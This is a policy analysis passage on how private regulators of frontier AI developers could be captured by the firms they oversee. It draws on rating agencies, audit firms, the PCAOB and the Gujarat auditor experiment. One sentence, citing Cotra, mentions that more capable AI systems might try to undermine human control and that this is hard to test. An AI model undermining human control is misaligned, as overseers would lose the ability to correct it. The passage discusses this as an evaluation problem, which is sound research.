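Google cites FINRA and NERC as examples but says much less about enforcement than about audits. Under its proposal, a developer would hire a professional audit firm every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. The developer could respond to the findings and plan corrections before the auditor finished the report, which would then go to the FARO confidentially. This would give the developer time to talk its auditor out of a criticism before the FARO saw it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would get an IVO's report at the same time as the developer.

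Hassabis would start with a voluntary scheme in which developers share their models with the standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. He wants the body running before the end of 2026 and says the frontier label would carry prestige, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. But in the voluntary phase, a developer that expected to fail could refuse to take part and lose only some of that prestige. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has asked for a precise plan for moving from voluntary to compulsory tests.

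If the tests were compulsory, the body could impose a severe penalty, since a developer could not sell anything in the US based on a model that failed. Hassabis describes no smaller penalties, so the body's staff might pass a model they had doubts about, as Ayres and Braithwaite's warning about drastic penalties suggests. The body could still ask for changes before deciding, and a developer whose model might fail would probably agree to many of them.

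Less is known about the plan linked to Bessent than about the other proposals. FINRA's example suggests that the industry would fund the body and that membership would be compulsory, but *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) notes that both the financing and the body's right to see models were still undefined. Thomas adds that the SEC has more experience than any other agency in supervising private regulators, but lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge cyber and biological threats.

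### A levy on computing power

Thomas's design goes furthest in separating a private regulator's income from the developers it might punish. Companies that provide computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to all their customers. The law would set minimum and maximum rates for the levy, as percentages of spending on computing. Within those limits, the private regulator would propose its own budget and its supervisor would approve it.

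Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns about $1 million a year, so a body with 300 of them would need $300 million a year. If the levy covered $300 billion of computing a year (an invented figure), a rate of 0.1% would cover those salaries. Much of the money would come from companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI, such as banks that rent servers. A developer that disliked a penalty could stop contributing only by using less computing power, which would slow its research.

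However, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell computing power and also build AI models, and Thomas does not say whether the levy covers computing that a company supplies to itself. If it does, Google might still pay a large part of the regulator's budget. Otherwise, Google could train its models without paying the levy, while a rival that rented servers would pay it. Covering all computing seems better, since even a company that paid 20% of the levy could not legally withhold it.

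The design also divides the penalties between the private body and the supervisor. The private body would examine developers and impose lighter sanctions, such as extra tests for a borderline model or closer monitoring of a repeat offender. Even for a regulator that depends on fees, these penalties put the least income at risk. The supervisor would handle major violations and could impose large fines or suspend a model already on sale. A developer could appeal the private body's decisions to its board, then to the supervisor and finally to a federal court.

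This division reduces the risk of a ruling like Alpine's, because a government agency would impose the penalties that could ruin a developer. It also gives the private body reasons to be strict, because the supervisor could punish it for failing to enforce its rules or bring its own case against a developer. Thomas expects the private body to act first to avoid losing control.

The supervisor is the weakest part of the plan. Thomas notes that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor would be under political control. He would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests AI models. CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and Kahn reports that some believed the office had lost influence in disputes within the administration. If the supervisor were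 unwilling to suspend a leading developer's model, the developer would face nothing worse than extra tests and monitoring.

Thomas hopes that a strong private board would make up for some of this. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Independent members would outnumber industry members by two or three, while on FINRA's board they outnumber them 12 to 10. A new member would need majority support from both groups. This requirement would protect developers from a board packed with their critics, but it would also let industry members block a candidate they expected to be strict.

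### OpenAI and Anthropic leave punishment to government

OpenAI proposes that Congress fund CAISI and require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release. A developer could not influence CAISI by withholding fees, but CAISI could not punish the developer either. It could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model anyway. A future Congress could therefore make the evaluations easier to avoid by cutting CAISI's budget.

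Large developers would also hire independent auditors each year. OpenAI says companies should face "enforceable consequences" for breaking the rules, but does not specify the consequences or who would impose them. It opposes blanket protection from liability, so people harmed by a model could still sue.

Anthropic's framework has stronger penalties. Developers would have to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, and civil penalties would depend on a company's global revenue and increase with repeated violations, Quartz (2026) reported. The government could also block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Under Anthropic's draft bill in October, officials would have had to go to court before blocking a model.

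Fines based on revenue would grow with the developer, unlike the FRONTIER Act's fixed fines. A fine of 1% of annual revenue, for example, would be $500 million for a developer with $50 billion in revenue. A fixed fine of $1 million a day for a single violation would take 500 days to reach that amount.

Neither framework needs a private body to punish the clients that pay it, because the government imposes the penalties. But the government would rely partly on reports from auditors and evaluators that developers had hired, and those reports might be lenient. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* also reserves binding penalties for government, but it tries to prevent this leniency by sending developers' fees through a fund that the regulator runs and limiting the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. The limit would depend on the size of the market. If there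 were only five developers, all of equal size, even a verifier that worked for all of them would get a fifth of its income from each and could not meet a 10% limit.

### FINRA's rules with only five members

Compulsory membership would solve the fee problem for an AI regulator about as well as it does for FINRA. Suppose developers fund a body with a $500 million budget, and the largest pays 40% of it, or $200 million. If membership were voluntary, a penalty that made that developer 50 percentage points more likely to leave would cost the body $100 million on average. If the law required every frontier developer to belong and pay, the body would lose almost no fees by imposing the same penalty.

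A large developer could still hurt the body in ways that no brokerage can hurt FINRA. Testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power, and a developer might provide much of it for free, as OpenAI did for METR's investigation. If the developer withdrew this support after a critical finding, the body would have to drop some tests or find the money elsewhere. The body also needs access to models before their release. Nguyen and colleagues write that companies now grant this access at their own discretion, one release at a time. They propose agreements that tie several years of funding to access, including access to models that a developer uses only internally, so that a company cannot quietly withdraw either.

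A law could go further and require developers to give the body access and enough computing power to test each model. The body would then depend on developers mainly for staff. People who can test frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them, and Thomas proposes that members lend employees to the committees that draft the rules. An AI tester who angers one of five developers may lose a fifth of the industry's possible employers, perhaps including the best paying, while a FINRA examiner who angers one brokerage can look for work at thousands of others. High salaries at the body and limits on moving to a developer would help, although strict limits would make it harder to recruit people.

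The small number of frontier developers also makes the most severe penalties less credible. When FINRA expels a brokerage, customers can move to one of more than 3,000 others. Expelling one of five AI developers would disrupt many businesses and perhaps government agencies that used its models, and it would leave the other four with less competition. A frontier body would be more likely to refuse approval for a single new model, because the developer could continue to sell its older ones. Frazier would still leave such decisions to a federal agency, or at least have them take effect only after a prompt agency review.

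Having few members could help enforcement in one way. Thomas argues that developers want their rivals to face scrutiny, and with five members each would notice if the body ignored a competitor's violation. If one developer skipped a test and released its model a month early, the other four could lose customers to it and would have reason to complain. But if all five found a test too slow or expensive, none would gain from its enforcement, so they would be less eager to complain when others skipped it, and their representatives on the board might argue for dropping it.

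Nguyen and colleagues would reduce this influence by keeping industry money away from the people who decide what counts as safe. Developers could pay for shared testing tools, but neutral funders would pay for the standards, and public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Frazier would divide the work by subject, with one private body for cyber risks and another for biological ones, each under the agency that already handles that field. No single body would have power over everything a developer does. But each body would be smaller and would need its own experts, who are scarce, so a developer that lent one staff or computing power could have even more influence over it.

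## Credit rating agencies and audit firms: large clients, few reviewers

A brokerage has to accept FINRA as its regulator, but a company that sells bonds can choose which credit rating agency to pay. Economists have measured how much this helps the companies that pay, especially the largest ones. Companies also choose and pay their auditors, and only four very large audit firms have remained since 2002. Because there are so few, closing one might do more harm than a government would accept.

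### How a bond issuer chooses its rater

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, on a scale with AAA at the top. Borrowers with better ratings usually pay less interest. Until the 1970s investors paid for ratings, but the three big agencies, Moody's, S&P and Fitch, now charge the issuer, the company or bank that sells the debt.

Issuers can sometimes find out how strict an agency will be before they hire it. *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market* (Baghai and Becker, 2016) describes this process for commercial mortgage-backed securities, bonds that banks create from a pool of loans on offices, shops and hotels. Losses on the loans fall first on the lowest-ranking bonds, which protects the bonds above them. Several months before the sale, the issuer shows its plans to the agencies. Each agency tells the issuer how much protection it would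 require for an AAA rating, and the issuer then decides which agencies to hire. An agency that does not publish a rating usually earns little or nothing.

Critics call this rating shopping, and it can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies study a $1 billion pool of loans and conclude that AAA bonds need protection against losses of 26%, 30% and 34%. If 30% is correct, the issuer should sell at most $700 million of AAA bonds. Instead, it hires the first agency and sells $740 million, and investors see only the most favorable of the three opinions.

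Chu (2013), in *Empirical Analysis of Credit Ratings Inflation as a Game of Incomplete Information*, compares the rating process to an auction in which each agency bids with its standard for an AAA rating. In this auction, ratings are biased because issuers publish only the best ones and because agencies lower their standards to improve their chances of being hired.

### What changed when S&P began charging issuers

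Moody's started charging issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used this gap to test whether payment affects ratings, comparing the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in companies' finances cannot explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

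S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. The increase lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that probably brought S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings can still be accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) studied the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting defaults, relative to agencies paid by investors. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, or issuers may have given it more information once they became its clients. But better information alone would not easily explain why ratings rose only where S&P had the most to gain. Issuer payment may have made ratings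 more informative overall while still favoring the best customers.

Charging investors instead would not remove the conflict. A fund that already owns a bond benefits from a high rating, just as the issuer does. In a study summarized in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), participants biased their ratings according to their client's position, but less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might notice.

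### Better ratings for bigger clients

In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) tested whether rating agencies favored the issuers that gave them the most work. They studied securities issued by banks between 1999 and 2011 and backed by pools of home loans and other debts. For each deal, they converted an agency's ratings into the extra interest that investors typically demanded at those ratings, so a lower number meant a better rating. They also added up how much of the issuer's debt the same agency rated in the surrounding 12 months.

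Large banks might have put together safer deals, so Efing and Hau controlled for signs of risk, such as the share of borrowers behind on their payments. They also compared how agencies that received different amounts of a bank's business rated that bank's deals. Bank of America, for example, gave S&P 76% more business than Fitch.

The final sample had 1,404 deal-agency pairs. When an agency had about four times as much business with an issuer, its ratings implied roughly 41% less extra interest, or 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.10 for an average deal. On $2 billion of debt, about the average size, that difference would save the issuer $800,000 a year if investors took the ratings at face value.

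Some of this could be shopping rather than favoritism, because a bank may give more work to an agency that already tends to rate it well. Either way, the lenient agency gets more of the business. Efing and Hau also cite a 2004 S&P memorandum that said the staff who managed client relationships should be consulted about rating criteria. The Justice Department later used the memorandum in a lawsuit.

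Two further results matter for AI. The favors were larger for complicated deals, where they would have been harder for outsiders to detect, and in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, when few borrowers defaulted and a generous rating was unlikely to be exposed soon.

Agencies also seem reluctant to downgrade a client when doing so would cost the client money. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's credit rating. Under a $2.25 billion loan agreement that Disney signed in 2005, for example, a downgrade from A to A- would have cost the company up to $225,000 a year. The median cost of a downgrade in the paper's sample was $520,000 a year.

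Herpfer and Maturana compared loans with high and low downgrade costs, and the same loan at different times, since a one-step downgrade may cost nothing while the next step is expensive. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost made a downgrade 26% less likely, reducing the probability from about 2.6% to 1.9% per quarter. The agencies were especially reluctant to downgrade when their own rating determined the interest rate and when the client was potentially more profitable.

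The pattern also appeared after a sharp fall in commodity prices, when the affected companies were visibly in trouble. This suggests that it didn't arise only because companies facing expensive downgrades hid bad news from the agencies.

The banks that made these loans apparently understood the problem, because they charged about 6% more interest above the base rate when the conflict was stronger. They also sold such loans to other investors sooner and more often. The buyers, such as mutual funds, knew less about the conflict than anyone else involved and did not demand the same compensation, so they probably lost the most from it.

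### Does reputation keep the agencies honest?

Rating agencies have long argued that their reputation protects investors. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* summarizes their reasoning: an agency would never risk investors' trust to keep a client, because its business is worth so much more than any one fee. This is plausible when an agency has thousands of small clients and investors can tell good ratings from bad ones, but less so when a few banks supply much of the work. An agency that loses one of those banks is certain to lose revenue immediately, while investors may take years to notice a lenient rating.

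Baghai and Becker used an episode at S&P to study what a rating agency does when its reputation suffers. In July 2011, S&P discovered inconsistencies in how it rated fusion deals, a type of commercial mortgage security. It withdrew its preliminary ratings from a deal that was about to close, and the deal collapsed. Issuers and investors were so annoyed that S&P got no work on new fusion deals for more than a year.

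S&P changed its method and gradually won back business. Its ratings were now 0.1 to 0.3 notches (the smallest steps on the scale) higher than those of Moody's and Fitch on the same bonds. The gap was larger for big deals and for issuers that sold a lot of these securities. S&P's ratings of other commercial mortgage securities, where it had kept its clients, did not change relative to its competitors'.

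Reputation clearly mattered here, because S&P lost an entire market over one mistake. But its clients left because it had disrupted a sale, and it seems to have won them back by being more generous. An agency needs a good reputation with both investors and the clients who hire it, and the two groups want different things.

The 2008 financial crisis was a much larger test. Investors lost huge sums on securities that the agencies had rated AAA, and the US government sued S&P. Chu and Rysman (2019) found that agencies had distorted ratings of commercial mortgage securities in favor of issuers, and that this distortion decreased after the crisis. The decrease is some evidence for the reputation argument, although stricter laws could also have caused it.

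Herpfer and Maturana found no such improvement for company loans. S&P and Moody's both settled with the government and promised again that business concerns would not influence their ratings, but they remained just as reluctant to impose expensive downgrades. The pattern was largely stable from 2001 to 2016. Investors in mortgage securities may have become more careful after their losses, but few people would notice if an agency waited an extra six months to downgrade a company.

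### What the reforms after 2008 left alone

The main US reform, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, set up an office in the SEC, which also supervises FINRA, to examine rating agencies every year. It also allowed the SEC to suspend or revoke a rating agency's registration for one class of securities, so an agency that rated mortgage bonds badly could lose that business and still rate companies.

The act also told federal regulators to remove credit ratings from their rules. According to Efing and Hau, at least 44 SEC rules relied on ratings in 2008. Clark and Hadfield thought that because of this reliance, nobody believed the government would withdraw its approval from a rating agency. Removing the reliance should therefore make the threat of withdrawal more credible.

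Issuers still choose and pay their raters. Congress asked the SEC to study a system that would assign agencies to structured deals, much as an experiment in Gujarat assigned environmental auditors. The SEC did not adopt one. About a decade after the act, Moody's, S&P and Fitch still issued around 95% of US ratings. If the SEC closed one of them, many issuers would have only two large agencies left.

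### Why prosecutors spared KPMG

The US government has closed a major reviewer once, perhaps without meaning to. In 2002 the Justice Department indicted Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, for obstruction of justice connected with the collapse of the energy company Enron. Clients left and the firm fell apart. A court overturned its conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

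That same year prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG, one of the four that remained. From 1996 to 2002 it had sold tax shelters that helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in taxes, and earned at least $115 million in fees, according to the Department of Justice. Weil (2005) wrote in *KPMG to Pay $456 Million In Settlement on Tax Shelters* that an indictment would have meant "almost certain death" for KPMG. A conviction would have barred it from working for public companies.

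Prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy but agreed to drop the charge if it met their conditions. The IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005) reports that the firm admitted criminal wrongdoing and that prosecutors charged nine people, including six former partners. KPMG also accepted an outside monitor and had to close its tax business for wealthy individuals within six months, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG settles tax shelter case*. A judge dismissed the charge in January 2007 because the firm had complied, the Los Angeles Times reported in *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG*.

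It is hard to know how much the fear of losing another auditor influenced this decision. An Associated Press story in The Spokesman-Review, *KPMG admits illicit conduct in tax case*, described Andersen's fate as hanging over the negotiations, but it also said such agreements were becoming common for other companies. Bristol-Myers Squibb had just agreed to pay $300 million under one, and nobody feared a shortage of drug companies. In both cases, prosecutors may have wanted to protect employees and avoid a long trial.

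KPMG's settlement was still substantial, at about four times the fees that prosecutors said it had earned. A firm expecting a penalty of that size would be deterred if it thought its chance of being caught was above one in four. A government can therefore deter a reviewer without closing it, provided the reviewer can afford the penalty. But once KPMG had survived, the other large firms had less reason to believe that any government would risk putting one of them out of business.

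### How the PCAOB punishes audit firms

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that inspects and disciplines the auditors of public companies under the SEC's supervision. Most of its money comes from a levy on more than 8,400 public companies, so an audit firm cannot retaliate for a penalty by cutting the PCAOB's income.

The PCAOB can impose many penalties short of closure. In 2025 it punished 27 firms for violations related to audits, according to Cornerstone Research's *PCAOB Enforcement Activity*. It censured and fined all of them and ordered 22 to improve their procedures or training. Three lost their registration temporarily and two permanently. A firm without registration cannot audit public companies. The PCAOB can also ban individual auditors, and the temporary bans it imposed that year averaged 2.8 years.

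Another penalty relies on publicity. When inspectors criticize a firm's quality controls, the PCAOB keeps the criticism confidential for 12 months and publishes it only if the firm has not fixed the problem by then. In September 2026 the PCAOB (2026) published the withheld parts of two reports for this reason. This penalty requires almost no resources from the PCAOB and gives the firm a deadline and a reason to meet it.

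The fines have varied enormously from year to year:

| Year | Cases related to audits | Total fines in those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | $1.5 million |
| 2021 | 18 | $1.1 million |
| 2022 | 29 | $10.5 million |
| 2023 | 37 | $19.7 million |
| 2024 | 40 | $35.5 million |
| 2025 | 33 | $17.6 million |

Most of the 2024 total came from one $25 million fine against KPMG's Dutch firm. The large accounting networks consist of separate national firms, so the PCAOB can punish one without threatening the whole network. In 2025, more than 90% of the fines fell on firms and people outside the United States. The largest was $3 million. Nine KPMG firms paid fines that year, including $700,000 each for the Brazilian and Canadian firms and $600,000 for the British one, CFO Dive reported.

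Politics seems to explain much of the variation in the PCAOB's penalties. The PCAOB imposed 76% of the audit-related fines in its history while Erica Williams chaired it, from January 2022 to July 2025. In the rest of 2025, it completed only five audit-related cases, which accounted for less than 2% of that year's fines. Its income did not depend on the firms it punished in either period. The SEC, which supervises the PCAOB, brought no cases of its own against audit firms in 2025, according to *2025 Developments for Auditor Regulations Under the US Securities Laws* (2026).

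Some members of Congress tried to abolish the PCAOB in 2025, but it survived and got a new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, in February 2026. Since then it has made its settlements easier on audit firms. In July it decided it would usually not name the company whose audit had gone wrong unless the problem was already public. It also stopped routinely requiring settling firms to promise not to deny its findings. *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), by Gibson Dunn, a law firm that defends auditors, describes former board member Christina Ho's proposal to move the PCAOB's powers to the SEC. Ho thinks the PCAOB spends too much and pursues minor violations, while Senator Elizabeth Warren has asked it for stronger enforcement.

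The PCAOB still punishes firms. It sanctioned the Brazilian member of the BDO network in July 2026, and in November it split its enforcement staff into five units, including one for cases against the largest firms (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*).

*PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the PCAOB also revoked the registration of 97 audit firms that month, the largest mass revocation in its history. Most of these firms were probably inactive. Under a rule designed to take effect in autumn 2026, the PCAOB can remove a firm that has neither filed a report nor paid its annual fee for two years. Removing 97 such firms would do little to show that the PCAOB could close one of the four that audit most large companies.

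### Lenient reviews of frontier models

A private AI regulator would face a worse version of the rating agencies' problem. An agency that offends one bank still has many other issuers to rate, while a regulator of frontier developers would have only a handful of possible clients. Frontier models also resemble the deals for which Efing and Hau found the largest rating favors, because they are complicated, outsiders can rarely check a reviewer's judgment, and the industry is booming. Investors eventually learn whether a bond defaults, but a developer could release many inadequately tested models before one caused a catastrophe, and a lenient regulator could keep a good reputation until then.

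Herpfer and Maturana's results also suggest that a regulator becomes more reluctant to give a bad verdict the more it would cost the client. Downgrades that typically cost the client about half a million dollars a year were enough to influence rating agencies. A month's delay to a frontier model could cost its developer a hundred times as much. A law that makes a certificate more valuable, for example by offering protection from lawsuits or making it a condition of release, gives developers a stronger reason both to seek one and to put pressure on the regulator.

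Developers could shop for leniency too. If a developer privately asked three regulators how they would test a new model and hired the one with the easiest test, the resulting certificate would be less reliable than the average one, even if all three regulators were honest. The supervisor could require developers to disclose every regulator they had approached, or require the regulators to submit their preliminary opinions. Neither rule would stop a developer from learning a regulator's standards from its past decisions.

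### When the supervisor cannot afford to revoke a license

The regulator might resist all this pressure if it expected to lose its license for giving in, but the supervisor would have to be willing to do without that regulator. If four regulators shared the work equally and one lost its license, each of the others would take on a third more work. If there were only two, the other's work would double, and people who can test frontier models are hard to find.

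Suppose a strict regulator catches 80% of dangerous models before release and a lenient one catches 40%. The supervisor discovers the leniency and compares its options over the next two years. If it does nothing, the lenient regulator will keep catching 40%. If it revokes the license and a strict replacement takes six months to start, nobody will catch anything for six months, but the replacement will then catch 80%, for an average of 60%. If the replacement takes a year, the average falls to 40% and the supervisor gains nothing by revoking the license. If it takes longer, the public is safer with the lenient regulator.

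This calculation leaves out the effect on other regulators, which would become stricter after seeing one lose its license. A farsighted supervisor might therefore accept a dangerous gap in oversight to deter them. But officials would be blamed if a model caused harm during the gap, while the benefits of deterrence would be spread over many years and hard to see. Regulators would probably expect the supervisor to back down, as the large audit firms could expect the authorities to after 2005.

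Suspending releases until a replacement regulator was ready would protect the public from untested models. It would also punish developers that had done nothing wrong, and they would lobby to save the lenient regulator. Under Ball's plan, revoking a regulator's license would expose all its clients to ordinary lawsuits. If those clients included two of the leading developers, the supervisor would face similar pressure to keep the regulator in place.

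Licensing more regulators would make each one easier to replace, but it would also give developers more chances to shop for a lenient one. Evidence from credit ratings does not settle which effect is larger. Baghai and Becker mention one study in which corporate bond ratings became inflated and less precise as competition increased, and another in which insurance ratings improved after a new agency challenged a monopoly. The effect of a new competitor may depend on whether it is the second or third in the market, or on how carefully customers read the ratings.

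The supervisor could also shorten the gap after a regulator closes. A government team that already tested some models could take over the most urgent work, and the law could cancel contract terms that stopped the regulator's staff from joining a competitor. The testers would still have their skills, as Arthur Andersen's accountants did after the firm collapsed. Most of the delay would come from new contracts, security checks and access to the developers' models, some of which the supervisor could arrange in advance.

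Penalties short of revocation would help, but a fine large enough to deter leniency might be more than a private regulator could afford. KPMG could pay several times what it had earned from its tax shelters, but a young testing company might go bankrupt, leaving the supervisor with the same gap that revocation would.

The supervisor could instead ban the managers who had changed the report, as the PCAOB bans individual auditors, and let the rest of the staff keep working. It could also revoke only part of a license, as the SEC can do with rating agencies. A regulator that had approved weak protections against cyberattacks might lose the right to assess cyber risks but continue to test for biological ones. Its clients would need a new regulator only for cyber risks, so the supervisor would have less to fear from carrying out the threat.

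## Environmental auditors in Gujarat: changing who picks and pays the auditor

Bond issuers choose and pay their rating agencies, both of which give the agencies a reason to be lenient. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers and the state's pollution regulator stopped about half of a group of 473 factories from choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. Their auditors then reported much more honestly, and the dirtiest of these factories began to pollute less.

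### How factories bought a clean report

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board oversees about 20,000 plants. In 1996 the state's High Court concluded that the board's inspections were not working and ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors as well. An auditor visits a plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measures the pollution in its wastewater and smoke, and sends a yearly report to the plant and the board.

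*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a system in which each plant picked and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the auditor's work. The system's rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certification every two years, and the board could strike off auditors that filed false reports.

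A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about $800 at the time. Plants paid about $480 on average, and some auditors and people at the plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. At those prices, many auditors cannot have taken all the measurements they reported. The board considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them only as a formality. Factory owners then sued to abolish the audits because the board did not follow up on them, but they lost.

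### Four changes at once

The study covered the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system in 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, enough to cover an audit and a small profit.
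- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. They audited a different class of plants, so they did not compete with the auditors they checked.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half of auditors received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

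More auditors volunteered than the researchers could use. The researchers raised the pool's money themselves, so the experiment did not test whether factories would accept a levy.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also visited a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, but the colleges found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, which was low enough to pass and probably less suspicious than very low readings.

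Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant met the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit when working under the new one. The improvement therefore can't have come only from better auditors joining the new system.

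About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others. Nearly all of the difference came from cleaner wastewater, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The difference also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. It shrank to 0.11 standard deviations when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings, although they had good reasons to think those readings were real.

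The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because the plants that cut their pollution had mostly been far above the limit and stayed above it.

### Which parts made auditors honest

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each change separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the pooled fee or the repeat measurements.

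Auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy only in the second year of the new system, so there is some evidence of the pay change's separate effect. The pollution that auditors reported under the new system had been falling as plants cleaned up, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the pay change began. Reported pollution did not jump under the old system. Something else could have changed at the same time, but the timing fits well with an effect of pay.

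The bonus was probably too small to work on its own. The researchers estimated that an auditor that invented its readings saved about $520 per audit, while the most accurate auditors earned only $350 more than the least accurate. Auditors may also have worried that the board would strike them off, or that they would get no plants to audit the following year.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depended on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if some of their measurements were repeated. If auditors were paid more but no measurements were repeated, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing numbers, or return some of it to the plant.

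### Vehicle testers that lose the drivers they fail

When customers still choose who inspects them, as in vehicle emissions testing, competition can make inspectors more lenient. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more vehicles, and customers were less likely to return to a facility that had failed their vehicle. The study was not an experiment, but both results are what one would expect if drivers avoid strict testers.

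The evidence on whether competition makes credit rating agencies more lenient was mixed. One possible reason for the difference is that a bond issuer must persuade investors, who may distrust a lenient agency, while a driver only needs to pass. A developer that needed a certificate to release a model would be more like the driver, unless its customers cared which regulator had signed it.

Bennett and colleagues argue that firms face the most pressure to be lenient when they cannot easily compete on price. Paying AI regulators a standard fee from a common fund could create this pressure if developers still chose their regulator. Regulators could not attract clients by charging less, so leniency would be one of the few advantages they had left to offer.

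### Why the auditors did not need to punish anyone

Gujarat's auditors sent measurements to the board, which could fine a factory or close it. The auditors themselves could do neither. In the year before the study, the board had cited about a quarter of the plants for violations and had cut off utilities at about 10% at least once.

An honest report therefore had consequences for the plant but did not affect the auditor's income. In the earlier example with three developers, a regulator was better off punishing a client only if the supervisor had more than a one in six chance of discovering leniency. If the client cannot leave, that threshold falls to zero. The auditor might still be tempted to do less work or take a bribe, so someone had to repeat the measurements.

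The board's enforcement habits also explain why only the dirtiest plants improved. When its inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off utilities in under 10% of cases, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little even if its auditor reported honestly. When pollution was more than ten times the limit, the board took one of these steps in more than 70% of cases.

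AI developers would probably respond to the government's habits in the same way. Under the FRONTIER Act, assigned reviewers would make developers worry more about findings that could lead to an emergency order, but might have little effect on corrections that developers can refuse. California law does not require anyone to send the state an audit report, so more honest reports might have no effect there.

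### Proposals to appoint AI auditors

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) propose a system for AI close to the one in Gujarat. Auditors would be appointed from a pool according to their expertise and paid with a mixture of public money and industry fees. A levy on computing power, like the one in Thomas's design, could supply the industry's share.

Stein and colleagues base their advice on nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, telecommunications and finance. Government bodies tended to do more of the auditing where outsiders could suffer severe harm, where risks were uncertain and where auditors needed sensitive information. The researchers therefore want government staff to take part directly in the most safety-critical tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of government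 employees for this. Private auditors could check a developer's management and security, or test a model from the outside.

The nine cases show who audits each industry, but the study did not measure how well the audits work. The argument for appointing AI auditors still relies mainly on experiments like Gujarat's, and frontier AI differs from textile factories in important ways.

The supply of auditors is one difference. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms were active in the sample, so the researchers could assign them at random and still have spare capacity. If only two organizations could test whether a model helps with biological weapons, each developer would know that its auditor would be one of those two. Appointing auditors by expertise would make the choice even easier to predict. A developer could then try to influence a likely auditor in advance, for example by offering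 jobs to the auditor's staff.

Checking AI evaluators would also be harder than checking Gujarat's auditors. The colleges in Gujarat measured the same pollutants as the auditors, at the same places and with the same equipment, so a large difference usually meant the auditor was wrong. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not agreed on how to test whether more capable AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that developers' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. Two honest evaluators could reach different conclusions from the same evidence. If their pay depended on agreeing with a second evaluator, they might report whatever they expected that evaluator to say.

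Repeat checks would work better for narrow questions. A second team could rerun a test of whether a model's safeguards block requests for help with a toxin, or confirm that a developer kept the records it claimed to keep. Auditors could be paid for accuracy on those questions and receive a flat fee for judgments about overall risk.

### An evaluator that takes no fee

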